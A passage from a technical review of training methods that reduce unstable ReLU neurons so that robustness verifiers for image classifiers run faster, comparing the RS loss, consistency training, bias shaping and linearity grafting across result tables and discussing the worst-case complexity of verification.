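| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | RS loss | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 234 | 52.6 s | 13.50 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | control | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 666 | 73.3 s | 82.91 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RS loss | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 54 | 38.8 s | 22.33 s |

On MNIST, the RS loss made the verifier's solving 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, solving was 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast. A stronger penalty made solving faster still. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network trained with the largest penalty weight had 16% as many unstable neurons as the one trained without the penalty, and the verifier solved its problems 65 times as fast. The network's test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

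These accuracy losses are small in percentage points because MNIST classifiers make few mistakes, but they are large relative to the control's error rate. At ε = 0.1, the control misclassified 1.06% of the unaltered test images. The moderate penalty raised this to 1.32%, an increase of about a quarter, and the strong penalty nearly doubled the control's rate.

The speedups cover only the solve time, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise because it relates most directly to verification. But a user also has to wait while the verifier computes its bounds. With this build time included, verification was 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.3 times as fast at 2/255 and 2.6 times as fast at 8/255. The time limit, on the other hand, makes the solve-time speedups look smaller than they were, because a problem that reaches the limit counts as 120 seconds however much longer it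 would have taken, and the controls had more of these.

On MNIST, most of the reduction in unstable neurons was in the second layer. At ε = 0.2, the number there fell from 143 to 54, while in the first layer it rose from 17 to 30. The control networks had fewer unstable neurons at larger ε, which was possible because Xiao and colleagues trained a new network for each value. In a fixed network, the number cannot fall as ε grows. The control for ε = 0.3 had little more than half as many unstable neurons as the one for ε = 0.1, but took almost twice as long to solve.

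Adding the RS loss hardly changed PGD accuracy on MNIST, but PGD accuracy was a poor measure of robustness at the larger values of ε. At ε = 0.3, the network with the RS loss scored 92.05% under PGD, while the verifier found adversarial examples for enough images to show that its true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. The verifier's results put the control's true robust accuracy between 77.99% and 83.83%, so the RS loss could have raised or lowered true robustness in that setting.

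At a perturbation size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, provable accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, while test accuracy fell by 3.5 points and PGD accuracy by 1.7.

### The hardest case

Provable accuracy rose most on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where it nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%. But test accuracy fell by 10 points, and accuracy under PGD attack fell by 4.5.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification, and the time-outs support this. The verifier timed out on 26.4% of images for the control network but only 2.5% for the network trained with the RS loss. True robust accuracy is therefore between 20.27% and 22.74% for the RS-loss network, and between 7.09% and 31.28% for the control.

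The control was probably more robust than the second network, by a few percentage points. Of the images on which the second network withstood PGD, between 76% and 85% are truly robust. If the same share applied to the control, its true robust accuracy would be between 24% and 27%, which is above the second network's upper bound. This is only an estimate, because PGD may miss more adversarial examples on one network than on the other.

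The penalty left fewer than 1% of this network's neurons unstable, compared with about 11% of the control's. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than this. Results from two other networks they trained in the same setting support this. One had the same architecture but used plain interval arithmetic for the RS loss instead of the improved version. The other was larger and also used plain interval arithmetic.

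| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved robust | Upper limit from verifier | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 33.46% | 666 |
| RS loss, improved intervals | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 22.74% | 54 |
| RS loss, plain intervals | 46.19% | 29.66% | 18.90% | 26.07% | 278 |
| RS loss, larger network | 42.81% | 28.69% | 19.80% | 25.20% | 247 |

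The network trained with plain intervals had five times as many unstable neurons as the one trained with improved intervals. Its provable accuracy was 1.4 points lower, but its test accuracy was almost 6 points higher, so many users would prefer it. The batch sizes also differed (128 images for plain intervals and 16 for improved ones), so the type of interval may not explain the whole difference.

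Xiao and colleagues' report that the RS loss raised provable accuracy in every setting holds only for the improved intervals. With plain intervals, provable accuracy was below the control's in three of the five settings: MNIST at 0.2 and 0.3, and CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On MNIST at 0.2, the network trained with plain intervals also had more unstable neurons than the control (217 against 198).

### Larger networks and rival methods

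The larger networks had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. Improved intervals needed too much memory at this size, so Xiao and colleagues used plain ones. They verified only the first 1,000 images because computing the bounds took 157 to 402 seconds per image.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the larger network had higher provable accuracy than the small one (95.60% compared with 94.33%), and the verifier reached a result for every image. In the other four settings, the larger network's provable accuracy was lower. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, it was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small network. The verifier timed out on about a quarter of the larger network's images in that setting, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 83.70%, and it may well have been just as robust as the small network.

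The penalty still reduces instability in the larger networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the number of neurons that plain interval arithmetic could not prove stable fell from 836 to 150. But the published results include no verification times for larger networks trained without the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty sped up verification.

Xiao and colleagues also compared their results with published ones from certified training. In their introduction, they describe their MNIST results at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 as the best so far, but their comparison lists 82.00% at ε = 0.3 for a method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, and 80.68% for their own. The 82.00% figure comes from only 500 images, so the two results are too close to rank.

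On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, rival methods already achieved clearly higher provable accuracy in 2018 than training for stability. At ε = 2/255, a method by Wong and co-authors had a provable accuracy of 53.89% and a test accuracy of 68.28%, compared with 45.93% and 61.12% for the RS loss. At 8/255, the method of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had a provable accuracy of 35.20%, compared with 20.27% for the RS loss, and was also ahead by about 14 points in test accuracy and 13 in PGD accuracy. Its ε was slightly smaller, at 7.65/255, but a 4% difference is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

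### How universal the method is

Xiao and colleagues meant the RS loss to work with any training procedure and any exact verifier, which they present as an advantage over certified training. Certified training methods often pair a training objective with a matching check, and the check can fail on networks trained with a different method. For example, when Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied their check to a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the robust accuracy they could prove was below 10%, and the reverse combination did no better.

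The 2018 experiments used one training procedure and one verifier. Xiao and colleagues' code can "in theory" work with any verifier, but it is set up for the one in the paper. Most of the evidence on whether the method works with other training procedures and verifiers therefore comes from later work.

The claim about training procedures has an important exception in deep pruned networks that use batch normalisation. This technique, which many image networks use, rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and spread and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. Li and colleagues found in their pruning study that deep pruned networks needed it to train properly, and that the RS loss then had little benefit. They attribute this to the loss interfering with the training of γ. The scale loophole is probably part of the problem, since reducing γ shrinks the product u·l without making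 a neuron more stable, and the next layer's normalisation can undo the change in scale.

They fix this by using −tanh(1 + u·l/γ²) and stopping this penalty from changing γ. The table compares both penalties with simply pruning the smallest weights, using the share of 200 test images that the verifier from *Beta-CROWN* proved robust.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Pruning alone | With RS loss | With normalised RS loss |
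|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 39.0% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | adversarial | 31.0% | 25.2% | 33.5% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | certified | 67.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 23.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 50.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 29.8% | 28.0% | 31.5% |

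The original RS loss never helped and usually did some harm. Many of the differences amount to only a few images, but nearly all are in the same direction. Penalising instability still worked after the architecture and training method changed, but not with the 2018 formula.

The claim about verifiers has held up better. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) tested the RS loss with three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, which use over-approximation and case splits instead of a full mixed-integer program. They trained each network five times, without adversarial training, and chose values of ε at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common, so that quick methods would not settle most problems.

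The RS loss raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points on a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers, and by 55 points on one with six layers. MN-BaB ran 14 times as fast on the first network. Across the combinations of network and verifier, the verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems. Test accuracy did not fall in any of these cases.

The benefit was much smaller on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where a very high share of neurons was already stable. The ε values were also far smaller than in 2018, at 0.012 to 0.020 for MNIST. The best way to compute bounds during training depended on the network and the verifier, and the tightest method slowed training more than fivefold. So the RS loss can speed up quite different verifiers, but the choice of bounds needs some tuning.

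Other penalties may work better with a verifier than the RS loss. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) compared the RS loss with a penalty based on u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line in the neuron's relaxation. Unlike the product u·l, this ratio stays the same when both bounds are scaled by the same factor. They replaced the same set of ReLUs in a CIFAR-10 network with linear functions, then trained the network with each penalty and verified it with α,β-CROWN. With the RS loss, 6.7% of neurons were unstable and the verifier proved 41.3% of images robust. With the slope penalty, 4.6% of neurons were unstable and the verifier proved 45.4% of images robust, but test accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

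The training method also can't be used on networks that are already trained and can't be changed. Retraining, like pruning, would give the verifier a different network to check, a limitation that *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out.

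## Later ways to reduce unstable neurons

Training with the RS loss requires computing bounds on every neuron at every step, and the penalty has little effect on neurons that are far from stable. Later researchers have tried training without computing bounds, adjusting individual neurons directly, and replacing some ReLUs with linear functions.

### Comparing each image with a perturbed copy

A stable neuron has the same sign at an image x and at every perturbed copy x′ in the input region. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, use this as a training goal. They call a neuron consistent if its pre-activation has the same sign at x and x′. Like Xiao and colleagues, they need a smooth substitute for this all-or-nothing measure, and they use the cosine similarity between a layer's pre-activations v at x and v′ at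 x′:

v·v′ / (|v| |v′|).

To get the network's total consistency, they add up the similarities of the hidden layers and subtract a measure of how much the predicted label probabilities differ between x and x′. Small layers count for more, because they divide the similarity of the r-th smallest layer by 2ʳ. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Pick a random x′ in the box around x.
2. Take ten gradient steps that lower the total consistency, moving x′ back into the box whenever it leaves.
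3. Compute the ordinary classification loss at x, subtract β times the consistency at x′, and update the weights to lower the result.

This is much like adversarial training, except that the attack targets the hidden layers as well as the output. The method needs no bounds, so the looseness of interval arithmetic in deep networks doesn't affect training.

Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for matching signs. If a layer's two neurons have pre-activations (10, 0.1) at x and (10, −0.1) at x′, the second neuron has switched, but the similarity is 0.9998. With (1, 1) and (1, 0.1), neither neuron has switched, yet the similarity is only 0.77. The penalty is mostly insensitive to switches in neurons with small pre-activations. These neurons often have small triangles in the relaxation, so this may not loosen the bounds much, but the verifier still counts them as unstable.

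Perfect agreement between x and x′ would not prove that the neurons are stable, because the search looks for the x′ that lowers the total most, and a particular neuron may switch elsewhere in the box. Training also checks only the training images. The final proofs are still sound because the verifier computes its own bounds for each test image.

Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. They verified them at three values of ε with α,β-CROWN, using 1,000 test images and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The small network has 4,804 ReLUs and the large one about 48,000. The table compares the RS loss with consistency training.

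| Network | ε | Unstable, RS loss | Unstable, consistency | Proved, RS loss | Proved, consistency | Time, RS loss | Time, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 34.1% | 13.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 3.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Small | 0.2 | 79.5% | 32.0% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 39.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Small | 0.3 | 98.6% | 46.1% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 99.8 s | 63.5 s |
| Large | 0.1 | 51.6% | 7.9% | 86.0% | 96.6% | 20.6 s | 4.0 s |
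| Large | 0.2 | 95.7% | 31.3% | 1.5% | 46.3% | 113.1 s | 68.4 s |
| Large | 0.3 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 108.3 s | 107.7 s |

Consistency training lowered test accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on both networks. At ε = 0.3, it left about 23,000 of the large network's ReLUs unstable, and the verifier couldn't prove any image robust.

The RS-loss networks in this comparison are much weaker than the small 2018 network, which had a provable accuracy of 80.68% at ε = 0.3, with only about 2% of its ReLUs unstable. The L1 penalty and pruning used in 2018 may explain most of the difference. Consistency training alone also gives a much lower provable accuracy than the 2018 network, even with a newer verifier, though its test accuracy is 1.6 points higher. When Liu and colleagues combined the RS loss with consistency training, the small network reached a provable accuracy of 79.0% at ε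 = 0.3, close to the 2018 result, with a test accuracy of 96.4%.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tuned each method to give similar test accuracy, then ran a verifier on 200 images at ε = 2/255. For a medium-sized network with about 74% test accuracy, the verifier proved 28.5% of images robust after adversarial training, 41.5% with the RS loss and 45.5% with consistency training. For a larger network with about 77–78% test accuracy, the figures were 1.0%, 2.5% and 25.6% respectively.

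In another comparison, both networks had a test accuracy of 75.0%. The verifier proved 33.0% of images robust for the network trained with the consistency loss, but only 1.5% for the one trained with the RS loss. The RS-loss network also withstood PGD on only 26.4% of images, compared with 56.1% for the other, so much of the gap in verified images comes from a difference in robustness rather than in how easy the networks are to verify. The consistency loss directly discourages changes in the output under attack, which the RS loss alone doesn't do.

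Increasing the penalty weight β eventually stops helping. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 3 to 9 cut the share of unstable neurons from 39.1% to 25.7% and halved the average verification time. But test accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.0%, and the share of images proved robust went from 34% to 32%, a difference of one image out of 50.

### Shifting biases and removing neurons

Xu and colleagues tested the RS loss with three verifiers and also introduced two methods that alter neurons directly during training. Both methods run every few batches and change only a small share of neurons each time.

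Bias shaping picks the unstable neurons with a bound closest to zero and shifts each one's bias until that bound reaches zero. For example, if a neuron has bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, raising its bias by 0.2 changes the bounds to 0 and 2.4 and makes it stably active. If the upper bound is closer to zero, the method lowers the bias instead and the neuron becomes stably inactive. Training then continues, so the other weights can compensate, though they can also make the neuron unstable again.

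Stable pruning zeroes the weights and biases of the unstable neurons whose upper bounds are closest to zero. These neurons are nearly inactive, so removing them should change the network's output relatively little.

Xu and colleagues combined each method, and the RS loss, with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable. Two of these use only samples, either the training batch itself or random points near each image. The other four compute bounds, using methods that range from interval arithmetic to linear bound propagation with optimised slopes. They tested the resulting 18 combinations on three networks in more than 36,000 verification runs.

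They made their own test problems because verifiers could solve 89% of the problems from the 2022 verification competition within 30 seconds, mostly with a quick bound or attack.

The RS loss generally did best when test accuracy had to stay the same. Bias shaping made more neurons stable but slightly reduced accuracy. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, it made another 7% of the neurons stable compared with the RS loss, while test accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. With a similar loss of accuracy, α,β-CROWN solved 1.67 times as many problems as it did on the network trained without a stability method. Stable pruning did best on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, but it raised the share of stable neurons by only about one percentage point.

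Estimating stability from the training batch alone was among the best options for the RS loss, along with two kinds of interval bound. This supports the idea behind consistency training, that a training method doesn't need the bounds that a proof requires.

These results measure speed more directly than robustness. Xu and colleagues count a problem as solved whether the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, so a network could score higher while becoming less robust. They also ran every verifier on a single processor core with 8 GB of memory, whereas α,β-CROWN normally relies on graphics processors. The speedups might differ on the hardware people normally use.

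Research on optimisation over trained networks uses related methods. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shifts biases after training to stabilise neurons that are almost always off, removes these neurons, merges similar ones, and then stabilises neurons that are almost always on. The aim is to reduce the number of linear pieces over the whole input domain, not to prove a classifier robust near particular images.

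### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

Linearity grafting goes further than encouraging stability, because it removes the ReLU from some neurons altogether. Chen and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network and proceed in four steps:

1. Count the images for which each neuron is unstable according to α,β-CROWN, and rank the neurons by this count. The rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the instability score.
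2. Rank the neurons by importance in the same way, using the size of the gradient at each neuron's output, which measures how strongly a small change there affects the loss.
3. Select neurons with a high value of γ × instability − importance. The weight γ falls from 2 to 0 as the selection grows, so the first choices depend more on instability and the last ones only on importance.
4. Replace each selected neuron's ReLU with a line, a·z + b, and continue adversarial training for 100 passes through the data. Each neuron has its own a and b, which training adjusts together with the network's weights.

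A grafted neuron never needs a relaxation or a case split, since its output is linear in z for every input. But it lacks the flexibility of a stable neuron, which is linear only within one region and so can be active around one image and inactive around another.

Grafting avoids a loss of flexibility only where the network has redundant bends. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two ReLUs that bend at the same point. Replacing the second ReLU with a line of slope ½ gives max(0, x) − x/2, which is half the original function everywhere, and doubling the outgoing weights restores it exactly. But max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) bends at two different points, and no choice of a and b can preserve both bends with one ReLU.

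The table shows results for six networks in which Chen and colleagues grafted half of the ReLUs. They ran verification on 1,000 images per network, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The perturbation size was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the others. Average times exclude images that the network misclassified or on which an attack had already succeeded.

| Network | Unstable neurons | Proved robust | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Time |
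|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 262 → 40 s |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 218 → 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 128 → 39 s |
| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | 19.9% → 6.0% | 0.8% → 38.1% | 76.7% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 46.1% | 46 → 43 s |
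| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 122 → 43 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 wide layers | out of memory → 4.4% | none → 28.3% | 90.7% → 62.6% | 73.6% → 49.4% | none → 156 s |

On MNIST, the verifier went from proving almost no images robust to proving most of them robust, and test accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell much more, by 17 to 28 points on the three deeper networks. Their PGD accuracy also fell by 14 to 24 points, so these networks probably became less robust while becoming easier to verify. The 11-layer network's verification time hardly changed because its original bounds were so loose that the verifier had stopped early without a result on some images.

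The wide network has 17.2 million parameters. It had so many unstable neurons that the verifier couldn't load it into 48 GB of graphics memory, even after 30% of its ReLUs were grafted. With 80% grafted, only 0.17% of the neurons were unstable, and the verifier proved 32.3% of images robust in about four seconds each. But test accuracy fell from 90.7% to 40.8%.

The paper's introduction gives ε = 8/255 for the 32.3% result, but the results table and experiment description give 2/255. At 8/255, Chen and colleagues report results only for the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Grafting half of its ReLUs raised provable accuracy from 0.3% to 4.7%. Grafting 80% raised it to 14.9% but lowered test accuracy from 66.5% to 46.8%.

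Provable accuracy depends heavily on which neurons are grafted. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting a random half of the ReLUs gave a provable accuracy of 3.9%, and choosing them by low importance alone gave 2.1%. Choosing by instability alone gave 38.7%, almost as much as the full method's 39.1%. The importance score mainly helps preserve test accuracy, which was 62.2% with the full method and 59.4% with instability alone.

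Most of the benefit of grafting seems to come from removing suitable ReLUs rather than from the trainable lines that replace them. On the four-layer network, replacing the same kinds of neurons with zero instead of a line lowered provable accuracy only from 50.4% to 48.4%, and test accuracy by 0.9 points. Grafting also requires a verifier that accepts layers with a mix of ReLUs and lines, and Chen and colleagues had to add this support to α,β-CROWN.

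### Grafting the most influential neurons

Han and Kim give priority to neurons that contribute a lot to the looseness of the bounds, whereas Chen and colleagues avoid neurons that are important to the output. A neuron that matters little to the output may also contribute little to the looseness. For each neuron, Han and Kim multiply the width of its range by the absolute value of the weight to each selected neuron in the next layer, and take the largest result over a sample of training images. They work backwards from the last hidden layer because the choice in each layer depends on which neurons they selected in the next one. They reserve only a small part of the selection for neurons chosen this way and choose the rest by instability.

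Han and Kim prove that grafting tightens a bound on how strongly the output can respond to the input if the line has a slope of at most 1 and stays within the ReLU's relaxation. The network's actual sensitivity can still rise. For example, if the next layer subtracts one copy of max(0, x) from another, the result is always 0, but replacing the subtracted copy with x/2 makes the result |x|/2, which varies with x.

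They tested both selection rules on the 17-million-parameter design, again at 2/255. Chen and colleagues' rule left 9.2% of neurons unstable, and Han and Kim's left 8.8%. Provable accuracy was 9.4% with Chen and colleagues' rule and 32.3% with Han and Kim's, while test accuracy was about 79% with both rules. Since the two networks had almost the same number of unstable neurons, the gain probably came from which neurons remained unstable and how wide their ranges were.

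The 32.3% matches Chen and colleagues' figure, but Han and Kim's network has nearly twice the test accuracy. The rerun of the older method differs from the original experiment, where grafting half of the ReLUs gave a provable accuracy of 28.3% and a test accuracy of 62.6%. The rerun network is more accurate than the original but harder to verify. Han and Kim could also load the network without grafting on a 48 GB card, and ran out of memory on fewer than ten images, so the memory barrier that Chen and colleagues met wasn't a fixed property of the architecture. Without grafting, though, the verifier proved only 0.2% of the images robust.

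Adding the slope penalty, an L1 penalty and weight pruning raised the large network's provable accuracy to 51.4%, with 1.2% of neurons unstable, but lowered its test accuracy to 68.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of 10, Han and Kim's selection rule raised a smaller network's provable accuracy from 1.8% to 25.5% and lowered its test accuracy by about 10 points.

The approach can also stabilize so many neurons that accuracy falls. On MNIST, the version with the slope penalty left only 0.25% of neurons unstable, compared with 5.05% for the older grafting method with the RS loss. But its provable accuracy was 81.8%, against 95.3% for the older method. Its PGD accuracy was only 86.7%, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its provable accuracy to the older method's level.

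### Costs and benefits compared

The table compares each method with the corresponding network trained without it. The 2018 times include computing the bounds.

| Method | Network and ε | Unstable neurons | Proved robust | Verification time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss, 2018 | CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 5.8% → 3.7% | 45.5% → 45.9% | 88 → 66 s | 64.6% → 61.1% |
| RS loss, Xu and colleagues | MNIST, 2 layers, 0.012–0.020 | down 26 points | not separated from counterexamples | up to 14 times as fast | no loss |
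| Bias shaping | MNIST, 2 layers, 0.012–0.020 | down about 33 points | up to 1.67 times as many solved by α,β-CROWN | not given separately | down about 1 point |
| Stable pruning | CIFAR-10, 3 layers, 0.0018–0.0026 | down about 1 point | not separated from counterexamples | modest gain | no loss |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 2/255 | 83.0% → 19.9% | 1.0% → 25.6% | 114 → 95 s | 77.8% → about 77% |
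| Grafting, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 2/255 | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 122 → 43 s | 84.9% → 62.2% |
| Grafting, Han and Kim | CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 2/255 | 17.8% → 5.6% | 1.5% → 46.2% | 122 → 65 s | 86.8% → 74.3% |
| The same with slope and L1 penalties and weight pruning | CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 2/255 | 17.8% → 2.9% | 1.5% → 50.6% | 122 → 27 s | 86.8% → 69.4% |

The last four rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same verifier and almost the same architecture, but their starting points differ greatly. Adversarial training left 83% of neurons unstable in Liu and colleagues' experiment but only 18% in the other two, perhaps because training did not keep the weights equally small. Liu and colleagues also used a shorter time limit and fewer images.

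Han and Kim's method has the highest provable accuracy of these four, and even without the extra penalties it beats Chen and colleagues' published result on both provable and test accuracy. Consistency training had higher accuracy under PGD attack, at 66.7% compared with 58.3% for Han and Kim's grafting without the penalties, so its network may be more robust even though the verifier can prove much less about it.

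Han and Kim also compared their grafting method with certified training on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Grafting took 39 minutes to train and reached a provable accuracy of 51.6%. Two recent certified-training methods took about three hours and reached 57.0% and 58.3%, but their test accuracy was about two points lower.

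## Whether the number of unstable neurons measures difficulty

Stability training reduces the number of unstable neurons, but it also changes the weights, the margins and the tightness of the bounds. Any of these changes could explain why verification is faster afterwards, so the speedup doesn't show that unstable neurons make a problem hard.

### The worst case

Exact verification is NP-complete even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with a single layer and simple requirements on the inputs and outputs, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it holds for networks with only ReLU activations.

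A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose which variables are true so that as few clauses as possible come out false. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four hidden neurons for each clause. Its largest possible output is

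(m − k)/3,

where k is the smallest number of false clauses that any choice can achieve. A verifier that could always bound this output quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

Each hidden neuron in this network has at most three incoming weights, however many variables there are, so sparse weights alone don't make verification tractable in the worst case.

Soltanalian shows that the hardness of such networks doesn't depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which real training would never produce. Even with random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network of this kind, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few computer scientists believe. The proof uses puzzles in which either every clause can be true at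 once or at least a tenth must be false. The difference in output between these two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise is too small to close the gap. Soltanalian points out that the theorem is about networks chosen by an adversary and doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard.

### What the count guarantees

The number of unstable neurons, U, sets an upper limit on verification time. Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so there are at most 2ᵁ linear programs to solve, and each takes polynomial time. The total time is at most 2ᵁ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, and stable neurons add only to the polynomial part. A network with a million neurons, of which ten are unstable, needs at most 1,024 linear programs for each wrong label.

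The number of inputs also limits how hard verification can be. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that m such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most about mᵈ pieces. With two inputs and 50 neurons, there are at most 1,276 pieces, compared with about 10¹⁵ on-off combinations of the neurons. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this fact to show that, for a fixed number of inputs, verification time for a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

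In a small example of Soltanalian's construction, a puzzle with three variables and eight clauses becomes a network with 32 unstable neurons, which would have 4.3 billion on-off combinations if they switched independently. But 24 of them only register whether one of the three inputs is above or below one half, so those 24 have just eight combinations. To find the exact maximum of noisy versions of this network, Soltanalian had to consider only 8,436 candidate points, where three boundaries or sides of the input box might meet.

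For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists every piece in about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial. Here n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers and d is the number of inputs. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logic puzzles take to solve.

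Adding neurons affects the two limits differently. In a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons can multiply the limit from the input dimension by about 1,000, but the factor 2ᵁ doesn't change if all the added neurons are stable. Which limit is lower depends on the problem. For a network with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 unstable neurons each, 2ᵁ is about 4 × 10³⁷ and the limit from the input dimension is about 10¹⁴. For a network that takes 784-pixel MNIST images and has one hidden layer of 100 unstable neurons, 2ᵁ is about 10³⁰ and the limit from the input dimension is 10¹⁵⁶⁸, which is too high to be useful.

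Plate and colleagues therefore track two indicators of difficulty, the number of stable neurons and the number of linear regions. A linear region is a part of the input space in which no neuron switches, so the number of regions is the number of on-off combinations that actually occur. They find the regions by starting in one and repeatedly crossing boundaries into neighbouring ones. This is feasible for their two-input networks but infeasible for an image classifier.

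### Why the limit is a poor forecast

Even the number of combinations that occur doesn't predict how many a solver has to examine. Soltanalian mentions a network built from a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each line between points i and j has two hidden neurons, which together compute

max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

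The output is the sum over all lines, and every hidden neuron is unstable.

The smallest output is 0, which occurs when all inputs are equal. The linear relaxation finds it without splitting any neurons, because minimising the sum pushes each neuron's output down to the lower edge of its triangle, where the relaxation is exact. Finding the largest output is NP-hard, because it amounts to dividing the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them. The network, the bounds and the number of unstable neurons are the same in both problems, so the difference in difficulty depends on whether the neurons raise or lower the quantity that the verifier minimises.

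The size of the margin matters too. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, design networks whose robustness they can prove by hand, so that they know the right answer when a verifier fails. In one design, pairs of neurons receive the same weighted sum but have different biases. A simplified version has 100 inputs s₁ to s₁₀₀, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

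m = Γ + the average over i of [max(0, sᵢ + 0.5) − max(0, sᵢ)].

The first neuron in each pair always outputs at least as much as the second, so the margin is never below Γ. But the relaxation treats the two neurons separately. At sᵢ = −0.5, it allows the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 0.25, so it can only prove that m ≥ Γ − 0.25.

If Γ = 0.3, this bound is positive and the proof is complete without any splits. If Γ = 0.1, the solver has to split. If it splits on the second neuron of one pair after another, it needs about 18 billion cases before every bound is positive. Both networks have 200 unstable neurons with identical bounds, and they differ in a single constant.

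Troxell and colleagues cite recent work that makes existing benchmark problems harder by destabilising ReLUs while keeping the correct answers the same, which is fairly direct evidence that more instability can still slow a verifier down. They object that this varies only one source of difficulty and propose describing each problem by several measured quantities instead.

### Counts and times in eleven networks

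The verification results of Tjeng and colleagues show how well the number of unstable neurons measures difficulty in practice. The table lists their networks in order of the average number of unstable neurons per image. "Labels ruled out" are wrong labels that the bounds alone eliminated, and "subproblems" are the cases the search explored.

| Network and training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean time | Mean subproblems |
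|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 87 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.8 | 7.3 s | 16 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.6 | 5.1 s | 32 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.7 | 5.1 s | 57 |
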